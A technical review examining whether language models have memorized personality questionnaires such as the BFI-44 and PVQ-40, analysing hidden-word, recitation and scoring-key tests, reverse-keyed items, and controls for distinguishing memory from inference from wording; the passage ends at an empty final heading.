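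Even a model that remembered every item perfectly would not score 100%, because several BFI items are identical apart from one word. "Is talkative", "Is reserved" and "Is inventive" all become "Is" followed by a blank. "Can be tense" and "Can be moody" also become identical, as do "Tends to be disorganized", "Tends to be quiet" and "Tends to be lazy". If the researchers hid the adjective in these items, as they did in their published example, the eight items produce only three different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can get at most three of the eight right, so its best possible score is 39 out of 44, or 89%. GPT-5 scored 82%, or 36 items, which is close to that maximum.

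That makes ordinary guessing an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's score on the BFI-44, especially since GPT-5 could also produce the items by number. The evidence is weaker for models in the middle, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which found 52% of the words but whose answers by number had an average rating of only 1.64. Gemini may have known many of the items without their numbers, or it may be good at completing sentences about personality. A score of around 50% on the PVQ-40 is very weak evidence that a model knows the items, because even the weakest models in version 1 found 40% of the words.

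The obvious control is to write new items that no model can have seen. A psychologist could write forty statements in the style of the BFI, hide one word in each, and compare a model's success rate on them with its rate on the real items. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that any claim of memorization needs a comparison like this. They measure how likely a model is to generate a text from its training data and how likely it is to generate similar texts that it was not trained on. They count the first probability as evidence of memorization only if it exceeds the second, which shows how predictable such texts are. They also criticize earlier studies for using passages too short to separate memorization from predictability, and a single hidden word is about the shortest passage possible.

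### Larger and smaller models

Han and colleagues suggest that contamination may increase with model size. They base this mainly on the scoring tests, where larger models did better. The hidden-word results on the BFI-44 mostly follow the same pattern. GPT-5 nano correctly filled in 20% of the words, GPT-5 mini 57% and GPT-5 82%. From smallest to largest, the three GPT-4.1 models filled in 18%, 25% and 43%, and the two Llama models 18% and 34%. The three Qwen3 models barely differed, at 21%, 19% and 23% in the same order.

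Larger models are usually better at predicting missing words in any text, though, so these differences could appear even if none of the models had seen the inventory. Reproduction by number is more informative, because the prompt offers little to reason from. On this task, size seems to matter in only some model families. The ratings rise from 1.90 to 3.07 to 5.74 across the three GPT-5 models, although the smallest refused most of the requests. GLM-4.5 scored 3.32 and its smaller version, GLM-4.5 Air, scored 1.86. But the three GPT-4.1 models all scored between 1.68 and 1.92, and the full model recited the BFI-44 no better than the smallest. The three Qwen3 models scored between 1.52 and 1.69.

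The GPT-5 results may therefore be due more to other changes between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 than to size alone. GPT-5's training data could have contained more copies of the inventory, or its ability to reason before answering might have made it easier to recall an item by its number. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about either model to decide between these explanations.

### Completing an item from its first words

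A common way to test for memorization is to give a model the beginning of a text and have it produce the rest. No published study appears to have done this with the items of a personality inventory. This method would avoid the numbering problem, since the model would see part of each item, but personality items are so short that the results would be hard to interpret.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) examined how this test performs on mathematics problems. Anand gave seven models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and counted a problem as apparently memorized if the model's continuation closely matched the real one. With 60% of the text shown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorized 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but 5.5% of those with 25 or more left. Across the seven models, between half and three-quarters of the apparently memorized problems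 had these short endings.

Many of those cases aren't reliable evidence of memorization. Anand also tested problems from a 2026 competition, held after all seven models were released. With 80% of the text shown, the models still reproduced the exact ending 6.2% of the time, often because it was a short standard request such as "Find m+n". Stock phrases shared between problems explained only about a fifth of the apparent memorization on the older problems. More often, the beginning of a problem largely determined its ending.

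Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, but none of the 44 BFI items has more than seven words after the opening phrase. Including the phrase doesn't help, because it takes up the part that the model would see. "I see myself as someone who is talkative" has eight words, and the first 60% contains nothing specific to the item. *KMMMU* (2026), a collection of Korean exam questions, avoids short texts for the same reason. Its test shows models the first 35% of a question and uses only questions longer than 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

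The test can sometimes work on shorter texts if the wording is distinctive. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles. All nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", but none could complete some of the others. A person would be unlikely to produce the second half of a riddle like that by chance. A personality item that begins "Tends to be" could continue in hundreds of reasonable ways, so a model's failure to write "disorganized" would not show that the item was unfamiliar, and a single success would be only weak evidence that the model recognized it.

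A version for inventories could use longer passages. If a model were given the first five items of the BFI-44, the next five would come to 23 words, enough to meet Anand's recommendation. The inventory's instructions, which begin "Here are a number of characteristics that may or may not apply to you", are also long enough to divide. A word-for-word continuation of either passage would be hard to explain without prior exposure to the inventory. Testing the model on newly written lists in the same style would show how often it produces the correct continuation by chance.

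### Models released in 2026

The newest models in the Seoul study are from 2025, and there appear to be no published results of this kind for 2026 models on an English-language personality inventory. The closest evidence is in *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which tested whether language models can stand in for people in surveys. It covered 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The questionnaires were in Lithuanian and measured work engagement, job performance and attitudes to change at work.

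The researchers asked for each item with two prompts, one giving only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, and the other showing the previous item and asking for the next. They counted an item as recalled if the answer's edit distance from the real item, adjusted for length, was 0.30 or less. The highest recall rate was 4.7%, and 22 of the 37 models recalled no items. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models mostly replied that they didn't know. Several Gemini models and some of the models with downloadable weights invented plausible Lithuanian items instead.

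These results don't show that newer models have stopped memorizing questionnaires. The Lithuanian translation of at least one of the scales was prepared for a master's thesis, so the models had probably seen few copies of it, if any. GLM-5.1 couldn't reproduce the Lithuanian version of the job performance questionnaire, but it produced English text that matched the original. Scoring against the Lithuanian wording counts even a perfectly reproduced English item as a failure.

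GPT-5's successors may well have memorized the BFI-44 at least as thoroughly as GPT-5 did, since the inventory is still online and more and more papers about language models reprint it. They could also refuse to recite it more often, in which case any test that relies on recitation would underestimate how much they have memorized.

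## Reciting scoring keys and flagging reverse-keyed items

Han and colleagues also ran three scoring tests on the same 21 models and four inventories. The model sees one item and, depending on the test, has to name the trait it measures, give the score for every possible answer, or choose the answer that earns a particular score. Most models did well, and the researchers concluded that models have memorized the scoring procedures along with the items. But the prompts contain much of the information that a model would otherwise have to remember.

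### The three prompts and their chance levels

The first prompt contains the inventory's name, a list of its traits and one item. The model replies with the trait that the item measures. The researchers grade the replies with F1, a measure that combines two proportions for each trait. P is the proportion of the items assigned to the trait that really belong to it. R is the proportion of the trait's own items that the model found. (Statisticians call R "recall", but here the name has nothing to do with memory.) The score for one trait is

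2 × P × R ÷ (P + R),

and the final score is the average over all the traits. A perfect score is 1. With N traits to choose from, a model that guesses at random should score about 1/N, which is 0.20 for the Big Five and 0.10 for the ten values in the PVQ-40.

The second prompt contains an item, its trait and the response options, but not the inventory's name. The model lists the score that each option adds to the trait. Two of the instructions matter for the results: "Apply reverse-coding if the item requires it", and a statement that all scores are positive integers. The measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's scores and the correct ones, taken over every option of every item. Zero is perfect. If a model assigns scores at random on a scale with K options, its expected error is

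(K² − 1) ÷ 3K,

or 1.60 points with five options and 1.94 with six.

Item 6 of the BFI-44, "Is reserved", is reverse-keyed. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, gives the item's number and wording. The scoring key in OUSHI's *Big Five Inventory*, a page from a research institute at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic, lists it under Extraversion as "6R", where R stands for reverse. If the options run from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", the correct reply for item 6 is therefore 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. For item 1, "Is talkative", it is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

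The third prompt adds a target score and asks for the one option that produces it, again with a reminder about reverse-coding. For "Is reserved" and a target of 5, the answer is "disagree strongly". Each item appears three times, with the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets. The measure is again the mean absolute error, here between the target and the score for the model's choice. On a five-point scale, a random choice misses a target of 1 or 5 by 2 points on average and a target of 3 by 1.2 points, which gives an overall error of 1.73. With six options, the overall error is 2.17.

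Random guessing is a weak baseline for the second and third tests. Without any knowledge of the items, a model could get an error of only 1.20 on the second test by giving every option a score of 3, and an error of 1.33 on the third by always choosing the middle option.

### Results on the Big Five Inventory

Across all models and inventories, the average F1 was 0.94. The average error was 0.44 for option scores and 0.45 for targets. The table gives results from the revised version of the study for 15 of the models on the BFI-44.

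| Model | Naming the trait (F1) | Scoring the options (MAE) | Hitting a target (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
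| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Random answers | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.73 |

Nearly all of the models could easily name the trait an item measures. Fifteen of the 21 had an average F1 of 0.97 or more on the BFI, which means that they misplaced about one item or none. For example, if a model's only mistake is to assign one Extraversion item to Agreeableness, its F1 is 0.93 on Extraversion, where it found seven of the eight items, and 0.95 on Agreeableness, where one of the ten items it assigned is wrong. It scores 1 on the other three traits, so its average is 0.98. The PVQ-40 had the lowest average of the four inventories, 0.91, but it also has twice as many categories as the BFI, and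 some of them, such as Conformity and Tradition, are close in meaning.

The average error for option scores on the BFI-44 was 0.41, well above the median of 0.05, and nine models made no errors. Six models account for more than 90% of the total error, and at least two of those probably had trouble with the task's format.

One is Llama 3.1 405B, whose error of 2.25 is well above the error expected by chance. Scoring a five-point item in the wrong direction adds an average error of 2.4 points on that item, so wrong directions alone would explain this result only if Llama had scored about 41 of the 44 items backwards. Its error was similar on the PVQ-40, at 2.29, although that inventory has no reverse-keyed items and a model only has to number the options in order. Yet its error on the BFI-44 targets was 0.53, far lower than chance, so it clearly had some information about which answers raise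 a trait score. Perhaps many of its replies were not the plain list of numbers that the prompt asked for, and the researchers' program counted them as wrong scores.

Qwen3 235B is a similar case. It hit every target on the BFI-44, which is hard to do without knowing how the answers are scored, but its error for option scores was 0.86. The error was 0.00 in the first version of the study, which used a temperature of 0. The higher error more likely comes from faulty replies than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

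These cases also weaken the researchers' suggestion that contamination grows with model size. In three model families, the largest model scored the BFI-44 options worse than a smaller one did. Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 14B, GPT-4.1 worse than GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama 405B worse than Llama 70B.

### What a model scores if it ignores reversal

A model can do much better than chance while ignoring reverse-keying completely, so the score of such a model is a more useful comparison for these errors than chance. Han and colleagues don't calculate that score, but it is easy to work out from the scoring key.

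Suppose a model scores "Is reserved" 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when the correct scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Its errors on the five options are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, an average of 2.4. According to OUSHI's key, 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed: three for Extraversion, four each for Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, three for Neuroticism and two for Openness. A model that scored every item forwards would be perfect on the other 28, so its error over the whole inventory would be

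2.4 × 16 ÷ 44 = 0.87.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite almost certainly numbered the options in ascending order every time, even though the prompt told it to apply reverse-coding where necessary. It scored exactly 0.87 with a margin of error of zero, so it got the same result in all three runs. Its results on the other inventories fit this explanation. It made no errors on the PVQ-40 and the MFQ, which have no reverse-keyed items. On the SD-3, which has some, its error was 0.40, which is the error that scoring four of the study's 24 items backwards would produce.

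Flash-Lite nevertheless assigned nearly all the BFI items to the right traits, because a model can do that from an item's topic alone. "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" are both about how outgoing someone is, and their direction matters only for scoring. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analyzing questionnaires from their wording, discusses a similar problem with sentence embeddings. The embeddings of a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item don't point in opposite directions, since they share the many features common to nearly all sentences. Some methods therefore use the scoring key to identify the reverse-keyed items and multiply their embeddings by −1.

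At the same 2.4 points per item, scoring one item backwards adds 2.4 ÷ 44, or about 0.05, to a model's error on the BFI-44. One such item would produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's error of 0.05, and three would produce Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.16.

GPT-4.1 may have ignored reversal on most reverse-keyed items. Its errors were 0.83 on the BFI-44 and 0.33 on the SD-3, both close to Flash-Lite's, but only 0.03 on the PVQ-40 and 0.10 on the MFQ. It had no trouble with direction in general, since its error on the BFI-44 targets was 0.36, about the same as GPT-4o's.

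A model that has never seen the PVQ-40 or the MFQ can score their options with zero error by counting upwards, so a low error on either inventory is no evidence that the model has learned the key. Han and colleagues describe the PVQ-40 as one of the two most contaminated inventories, and it had the lowest average error for option scores, 0.28. This error can't be fairly compared with the BFI-44's, because scoring the BFI-44 correctly also requires noticing which items to reverse.

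### Knowing the scores but missing the target

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct score for every option of every BFI-44 item in all three runs. When asked to choose the option that produced a given score, their choices missed the target by an average of 0.38 and 0.46 points, respectively. This is odd, since both tests use the same information. A model that scores "disagree strongly" as 5 points on "Is reserved" should be able to pick that option when the target is 5.

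One possible reason is that the models sometimes failed to reverse the scale. A model that treats a reverse-keyed item as an ordinary one misses the lowest and highest targets by 4 points each and hits the middle one, for an average error of 8/3, or 2.67 points. Doing this on all 16 reverse-keyed items would give an overall error of 2.67 × 16 ÷ 44 = 0.97. GPT-4o's error is about 40% of that and Claude's is nearly half. Each run had 32 requests that paired a reverse-keyed item with an extreme target. Choosing the wrong extreme in about 12 of them would produce GPT-4o's error, and about 15 would produce Claude's.

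But failure to reverse items can't fully explain the errors, because both models also missed targets on the PVQ-40. GPT-4o's error there was 0.86, more than twice its error on the BFI-44, even though it scored the PVQ-40's options almost perfectly. Claude's error was 0.33, with no variation between runs. A model would get that result if, on every item, it hit the lowest and highest targets and missed the middle one by one option. A six-point scale has no midpoint, so some of these misses may come from which option a model treats as the middle.

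The same caution applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its error of 1.04 on the BFI-44 targets is close to the 0.97 that a model would get if it never reversed items, and ignored reversal probably explains much of that error. But Flash-Lite also missed the PVQ-40 targets by 0.57, so it made other mistakes. Its option scores are much better evidence that it ignored reversal.

Reasoning may explain why some models did much better than others on this test. Seven models missed the BFI-44 targets by 0.04 or less: the three GPT-5 models, the three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.5. All seven can write out their reasoning before they answer. The older models that lack this ability, including GPT-4o, missed by between 0.28 and 0.87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons first only if a developer turns the feature on. A model that lists the scores of all five options writes the intermediate step in its reply, but a model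 that must name a single option immediately has to work out the item's direction and find the matching answer without writing anything down. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, hit essentially every target, although it had found only about a quarter of the hidden words in the BFI-44.

That last comparison weakens the researchers' interpretation of this test. They expected models that had memorized both an inventory's wording and its scoring to hit the targets. But GPT-5 nano, which showed little sign of having memorized the wording, missed less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found 67% of the hidden words. Success seems to depend more on whether a model can work through two steps than on how much of the inventory it has memorized. The test also asks for a score on only one item at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model could produce a chosen total for Extraversion over a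 whole questionnaire.

### Why the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had the largest errors

The MFQ had the highest average errors of the four inventories, 0.70 for option scores and 0.68 for targets. Its unusual response scale may be one reason. The scale runs from 0 to 5, but the option-scoring prompt described all scores as positive integers, which excludes zero.

The researchers almost certainly treated 1 to 6 as the correct scale, so the scale probably isn't to blame for the errors in option scores. If they had counted 0 to 5 as correct, a model that followed the prompt and answered 1 to 6 would have been off by one point on every option, for an error of 1.00. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error was 0.00 and GPT-5's was 0.03.

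Most of the errors look like needless reversals. Scoring an item backwards on a six-point scale produces errors of 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across the six possible answers, an average of 3 points. The MFQ has 30 scored items, excluding two attention checks, so each wrongly reversed item adds 3 ÷ 30 = 0.10 to a model's error. In the first version of the study, which ran each test once, 16 of the 21 models had errors that were exact multiples of 0.10. GPT-4o mini's error of 2.00, worse than chance, is what scoring 20 of the 30 items backwards would produce. GPT-5's error of 0.03 in the revised version matches one reversed item in one of three runs.

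The wording of the items makes such mistakes understandable. MFQ respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, including "Whether or not someone acted unfairly". Rating this item as extremely relevant counts toward a high Fairness score. But because the item mentions unfairness and the prompt has just mentioned reverse-coding, a model that reads carelessly might reverse it. Flash-Lite avoided this mistake because it never reversed anything. GPT-5, which did reverse items correctly on the BFI-44, also avoided it, so it either had memorized how to score the MFQ or read the items more carefully than the other models did.

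The zero-based scale is a better explanation for the missed targets. Six models that were nearly perfect on the targets of the other three inventories (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 235B) all missed the MFQ targets by 0.31 to 0.53 points. The target prompt doesn't mention positive integers, so it doesn't show whether the lowest score is 0 or 1. Suppose the researchers numbered the options from 1 to 6 and a model assumed 0 to 5. It would choose one option too high for the lowest and middle targets, but the right one for the highest, since there is no option above it. Its average error would be 0.67 points. The six models' errors are roughly half to four-fifths of that, so they could have made this assumption for many of the items but not all.

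This explanation remains a guess, because neither the prompts nor the results tables include the researchers' target numbers for the MFQ. Those numbers should be in the code released with the study. A rerun with the score range in the prompt would also show how much of the error comes from the scale.

### Applying a key and reciting one

A model can pass all three tests without having memorized a scoring key, although Han and colleagues call them measures of "evaluation memorization" or its consequences. The first prompt shows the item and lists the possible traits. The other two show the item, name its trait and mention reverse-coding, so the model only has to supply the item's direction, which usually follows from the other information.

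Naming the trait helps most with items about emotional stability, because some inventories score that pole and others score Neuroticism. Item 9 of the BFI-44, "Is relaxed, handles stress well", is reverse-keyed because the inventory measures Neuroticism, which the prompt names.

A slightly harder test would give the inventory's name and the item, leave out the trait and the reminder about reverse-coding, and ask how many points "agree strongly" earns. For item 9 the correct answer is 1, but a model that treated high scores as good would answer 5. Even this test would allow some guessing, since many texts mention that the Big Five include Neuroticism.

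To test whether a model can recite a scoring key, researchers would have to leave out the items' text. They could, for example, ask only for the numbers of the reverse-scored items on the BFI-44. In OUSHI's key, these are 2, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 21, 23, 24, 27, 31, 34, 35, 37, 41 and 43. There seem to be no published results from such a test for any personality inventory.

A model would be very unlikely to produce a correct list by luck, because sixteen different numbers chosen at random from 1 to 44 would include only about six of the right ones, and the chance of getting all sixteen right is roughly one in 400 billion. Researchers could also ask whether each item is reverse-keyed, one number at a time, but a model that always answered "no" would be right for 28 of the 44 items, or 64%. A better measure than overall accuracy would be how many of the 16 reverse-keyed items the model identifies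 and how many of the other 28 it wrongly includes.

Asking for each item's trait as well as its keying direction would add little on this inventory, because the trait can be worked out from the fixed rotation for the first forty items. The reverse-keyed items follow no such simple pattern.

The HEXACO-100, a 100-item inventory that measures six broad traits, would be an even more demanding test. Exactly half of its items are reverse-keyed, so a model that answered "no" each time it was asked whether an item is reverse-keyed would be right only 50% of the time, and a random list of 50 item numbers would contain about 25 correct ones. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), which used the inventory to study gender bias in language models across several languages, lists all 50 reverse-keyed items by number only, beginning 1, 6, 9, 10, 12, 13. Keys therefore circulate online without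 the items, in a form that a model could memorize separately.

A model could list every reverse-keyed item correctly without having memorized the scoring key. GPT-5 can reproduce most of the BFI-44 by number, so it could recall that item 6 is "Is reserved", work out that it is reverse-keyed, and check the other 43 items the same way. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by testing models that can't recite the items. If GPT-4o, for example, could list the 16 reverse-keyed numbers, it would probably have learned them from a scoring key.

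For models like GPT-5, researchers could check the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward its answer, to see whether the model goes through the items first. They could also turn reasoning off where a model allows it and ask for the reverse-keyed item numbers immediately. As a control, they could ask the same question about a 44-item inventory that doesn't exist. If a model confidently lists sixteen numbers for the invented test, it can make up a key, so a partly correct list for the BFI-44 would be weaker evidence that it has memorized the real one.

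## Working out what an item measures from its wording

Most of the 21 models Han and colleagues tested could name the trait behind nearly every item, with an average F1 of 0.94, but few could reproduce an item's wording from its number. The most likely reason is that most personality items are what psychologists call transparent, meaning it is obvious what they measure.

*Construct-irrelevant item attributes* gives "I am conscientious" as an extreme example of a transparent item, one whose wording shows what it measures, and contrasts it with subtle items such as "I enjoy detective stories", from the MMPI. When items are transparent, a good reader who has not memorized them could pass many of the tests that researchers have taken as signs of memorization.

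### Asking whether an item measures a trait

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, examined how easily models can tell what an item measures. The results below are from a later version of the study, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. Several members of the group are also in Han and colleagues' group.

Each prompt contains one item and the definition of one trait or value, and the model answers yes or no to whether the item measures it. Agreeableness, for example, is defined as "The tendency to be compassionate, cooperative, trusting, and helpful toward others". Each item appears once with every trait or value in its inventory, so the BFI-44 takes 220 questions and the PVQ-40 takes 400. The prompt doesn't name the inventory, and it supplies the definition, so answering doesn't require prior knowledge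 of what psychologists mean by Agreeableness.

The researchers used the BFI-44, the PVQ-40 and a short form of each. They compared these with Value Portrait, a set of 520 replies to everyday queries that people had sent to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. All seven models have downloadable weights. The table gives each model's F1, averaged over traits.

| Model | BFI-44 | BFI-10 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Value Portrait |
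|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

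A model that answered yes to every question would score about 0.33 on the BFI-44, 0.18 on the PVQ-40 and 0.12 on Value Portrait. All seven models scored far higher on the BFI-44 and PVQ-40, but none scored higher on Value Portrait.

Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 on Extraversion and Neuroticism, 0.71 on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and 0.89 on Openness. A model would get exactly these scores if it answered yes to every forward-keyed item and no to all 16 reverse-keyed ones, with no other errors. Qwen2.5-72B apparently did this, separating the two keying directions perfectly, even though the prompt asked it to include reverse-scored items. A model relying on a memorized key would have assigned "Is reserved" to Extraversion. Qwen2.5-72B seems instead to have checked whether the statement fitted the trait's definition, and "Is reserved" doesn't describe an extravert.

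On the PVQ-40, models usually erred by saying yes too often. Gemma3-4B scored 0.28 on Security because it accepted four of the five Security items along with 20 items that measure something else. Many of these mistakes are understandable, because Schwartz's values overlap. One Achievement item describes people who want others to admire what they do, and the definition of Power begins with "Social status and prestige", so a careful reader could say the item measures both values. In Han and colleagues' version of the task, models had to choose one value from a list, which may be why they averaged 0.91 on this inventory.

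### Why the everyday replies were so hard

The contrast with Value Portrait is less informative than it looks, because Value Portrait's correct answers come from a different source. In that study, 681 people filled in the BFI-10 and PVQ-21 and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, with about 46 ratings for each reply. Value Portrait tagged a reply with a trait if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or higher with their scores on that trait, although nobody had written the replies to measure traits. This is close to what Johnson calls an external strategy, which can select items that look unrelated to the trait.

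In one example, someone about to marry asks what to do if the fiancé's seriously ill father dies close to the wedding. The reply advises postponing the wedding out of respect for the family. Its tags are Conformity and Conscientiousness, but a reader could easily have guessed Benevolence.

The tags are too noisy for any reader, human or machine, to score well against them. Some are probably accidents. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a trait would reach a correlation of 0.30 about 2% of the time. There were 520 replies and 15 traits and values, so chance alone could produce around 170 tags, a third of the 514 in the dataset. The tags do have some validity. When Choi and colleagues checked them on people whose ratings were not used in the tagging, questionnaire profiles predicted the ratings better than chance, but the partial correlations were only 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits.

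The prompts also differed, because the researchers asked whether a Value Portrait text "primarily" measured the trait. The questionnaire prompts don't include that word, and it could have discouraged models from accepting a reply's secondary tags. The F1 of 0.09 therefore shows that models couldn't predict the tags, but it doesn't show that a writer's personality can't be inferred from everyday writing. The high scores on the questionnaires don't depend on this comparison.

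### A test with no chatbot

Choi and colleagues also used a sentence encoder, an embedding model for whole sentences, to check whether each item was closest to the definition of its own trait. This was true of 77% of the BFI-44 items and 78% of the PVQ-40 items, compared with 20% and 10% for random guessing. On Value Portrait, the encoder correctly matched 26% of the replies with trait tags and 11% of those with value tags, about the same as guessing. However, they gave it only the replies, without the queries they answered.

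Items also resembled other items for the same trait. In the BFI-44, the average similarity was 0.42 between items that share a trait and 0.33 between items that don't. Four other encoders gave the same general pattern, with smaller differences for two of them.

This test shows that an item's wording carries most of the information needed to name the trait. The encoder is given no instructions, test name or scoring key, and it can't reason about what a psychologist might have intended. It still matches about three-quarters of the items to the correct trait by a fixed calculation. Encoders are also trained on large collections of text, which may have included some of the items, but this one has no obvious way to use that exposure because the calculation compares only the meaning of two texts.

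Earlier software was worse at interpreting personality items. *semanticfa* describes a 2014 study by Arnulf and colleagues in which the meaning of items predicted almost nothing about people's answers to a five-factor inventory. Later work with sentence encoders did recover structure in such inventories.

The encoder result covers only an item's subject, not its scoring direction.

### What inference can and cannot explain

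Inference from wording is enough to explain how models assign items to traits. If models needed to remember the items, those with poor recall should also have had trouble naming the traits, and they mostly didn't. In Han and colleagues' revised results for the BFI-44, GLM-4-32B filled in only 12% of the hidden words but had an F1 of 0.93 for naming traits. GPT-4o mini filled in 17% and had an F1 of 0.96. A model with poor recall could still recognize an item it can't complete, but these results can be explained without assuming that.

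Inference from wording can explain most of the results on scoring direction as well. Qwen2.5-72B's answers suggest that it could tell the direction of every BFI-44 item once it had the trait's definition. The needless reversals on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also look like mistakes from a hasty reading, since a model that had memorized the key would not have made them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of Lithuanian workplace questionnaires offers further evidence that models can work out what an item measures from its wording. The models could recall almost none of the items, yet all 31 models that the researchers tested more than once tended to answer forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. They could hardly have relied on memorized Lithuanian wording, though they may have seen the English originals.

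The hidden-word results fall in between, because a reader can guess some of the words but probably not enough to match GPT-5's score on the BFI-44.

A model can't infer an item's wording from its number alone, so GPT-5's reproduction of most of the BFI-44 is the only one of these results that clearly requires memory.

When GPT-5 names the trait an item measures, it may be inferring the trait from the wording or recalling it from training. A model that has memorized an inventory can do either, and both methods usually give the same answer. To find out which one a model uses, researchers need cases where the two would give different answers.

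### People who have never seen the test

The simplest comparison would be to give the same items, definitions and yes-or-no questions to people who don't know the inventory. If they did as well as the models, memory would not be needed to explain the models' performance. Choi and colleagues note that their data include no human version of the recognition test.

In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025), ten psychology graduate students in Naples rated how necessary each item was for measuring each of the Big Five traits. The researchers assigned each item to the trait for which the most students had rated it positively. This method identified the correct trait for 72% of the items in the Italian BFI and 82% of 50 items from the Big Five Questionnaire, which describes behavior in more detail.

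The 72% is well below the best language models' F1 on the BFI-44. Memory may not explain the difference, since a plain sentence encoder reached 80% on an English translation of the same items. The encoder had some help, because Milano and colleagues compared each item with the other items grouped by trait according to the key. The students' task also differed from the models', since an item can belong to a trait without seeming necessary for measuring it. Psychology graduates have almost certainly studied the Big Five, so they can't stand in for people who have never seen such a test.

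*Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) tested how well lay people, academic psychologists and language models predict how strongly people's answers to two items correlate. This task is related to naming the trait an item measures, but it can't replace a comparison of how well the groups name traits.

### Items that no model has seen

Researchers can also keep the same reader and reword the items. Choi and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make each item's trait less obvious without changing the trait or the scoring direction. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

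This made the items harder for models to recognize, but far from impossible. With an eighth model included, the average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40. The encoder's accuracy fell much further, from 77% to 48% on the BFI-44 and from 78% to 43% on the PVQ-40.

The models could not have memorized sentences written for the study, so their scores on those sentences are the most direct evidence that they can work out a trait by reading. These scores probably understate the ability, because the researchers deliberately removed the best clues. The drop in scores is harder to interpret, because rewriting removed both the obvious trait words and the familiar wording, and either loss could have lowered the scores. A third version that changed the wording but kept the trait equally obvious, such as "talks a lot" for "is talkative", would separate the two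 effects. If scores on that version matched those on the original items, familiarity with the original wording would have contributed little.

### Misleading items and false numbers

Researchers could test whether a model remembers the scoring key by using items scored against their apparent meaning, such as the subtle items on the MMPI. They could show a model "I enjoy detective stories" and ask which scales it counts toward and whether "true" or "false" earns the point. There seem to be no published results from such a test. Correct answers on many of these items would be strong evidence of memory, but wrong answers might mean only that the model had never learned that particular key.

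Tests of recall would be more informative if they also asked for item numbers that don't exist. The BFI-44 has no item 52, so a model asked for it should reply that it doesn't exist. If the model instead writes a plausible sentence about being sociable, it is inventing an item, and researchers should be more skeptical of its vaguer answers to real item numbers. Han and colleagues describe no such control. It matters little for GPT-5's near-exact answers, but it would help researchers interpret other models' answers that were only roughly similar to the real items.

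*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models that predict the progress of drug programmes are recalling recorded outcomes. The test mixed 286 benchmark entries with 32 that were absent from the records, and it allowed "unknown" as an answer. It also asked for the number of programmes recorded for each entry, which biological reasoning can't supply. The models' numbers had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the real ones. Item numbers in a personality inventory are similarly arbitrary, so asking for them could help distinguish recall from inference based on wording. The paper also acknowledges that showing a model has access to a record doesn't establish what produced any one prediction.

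### Why the worry remains either way

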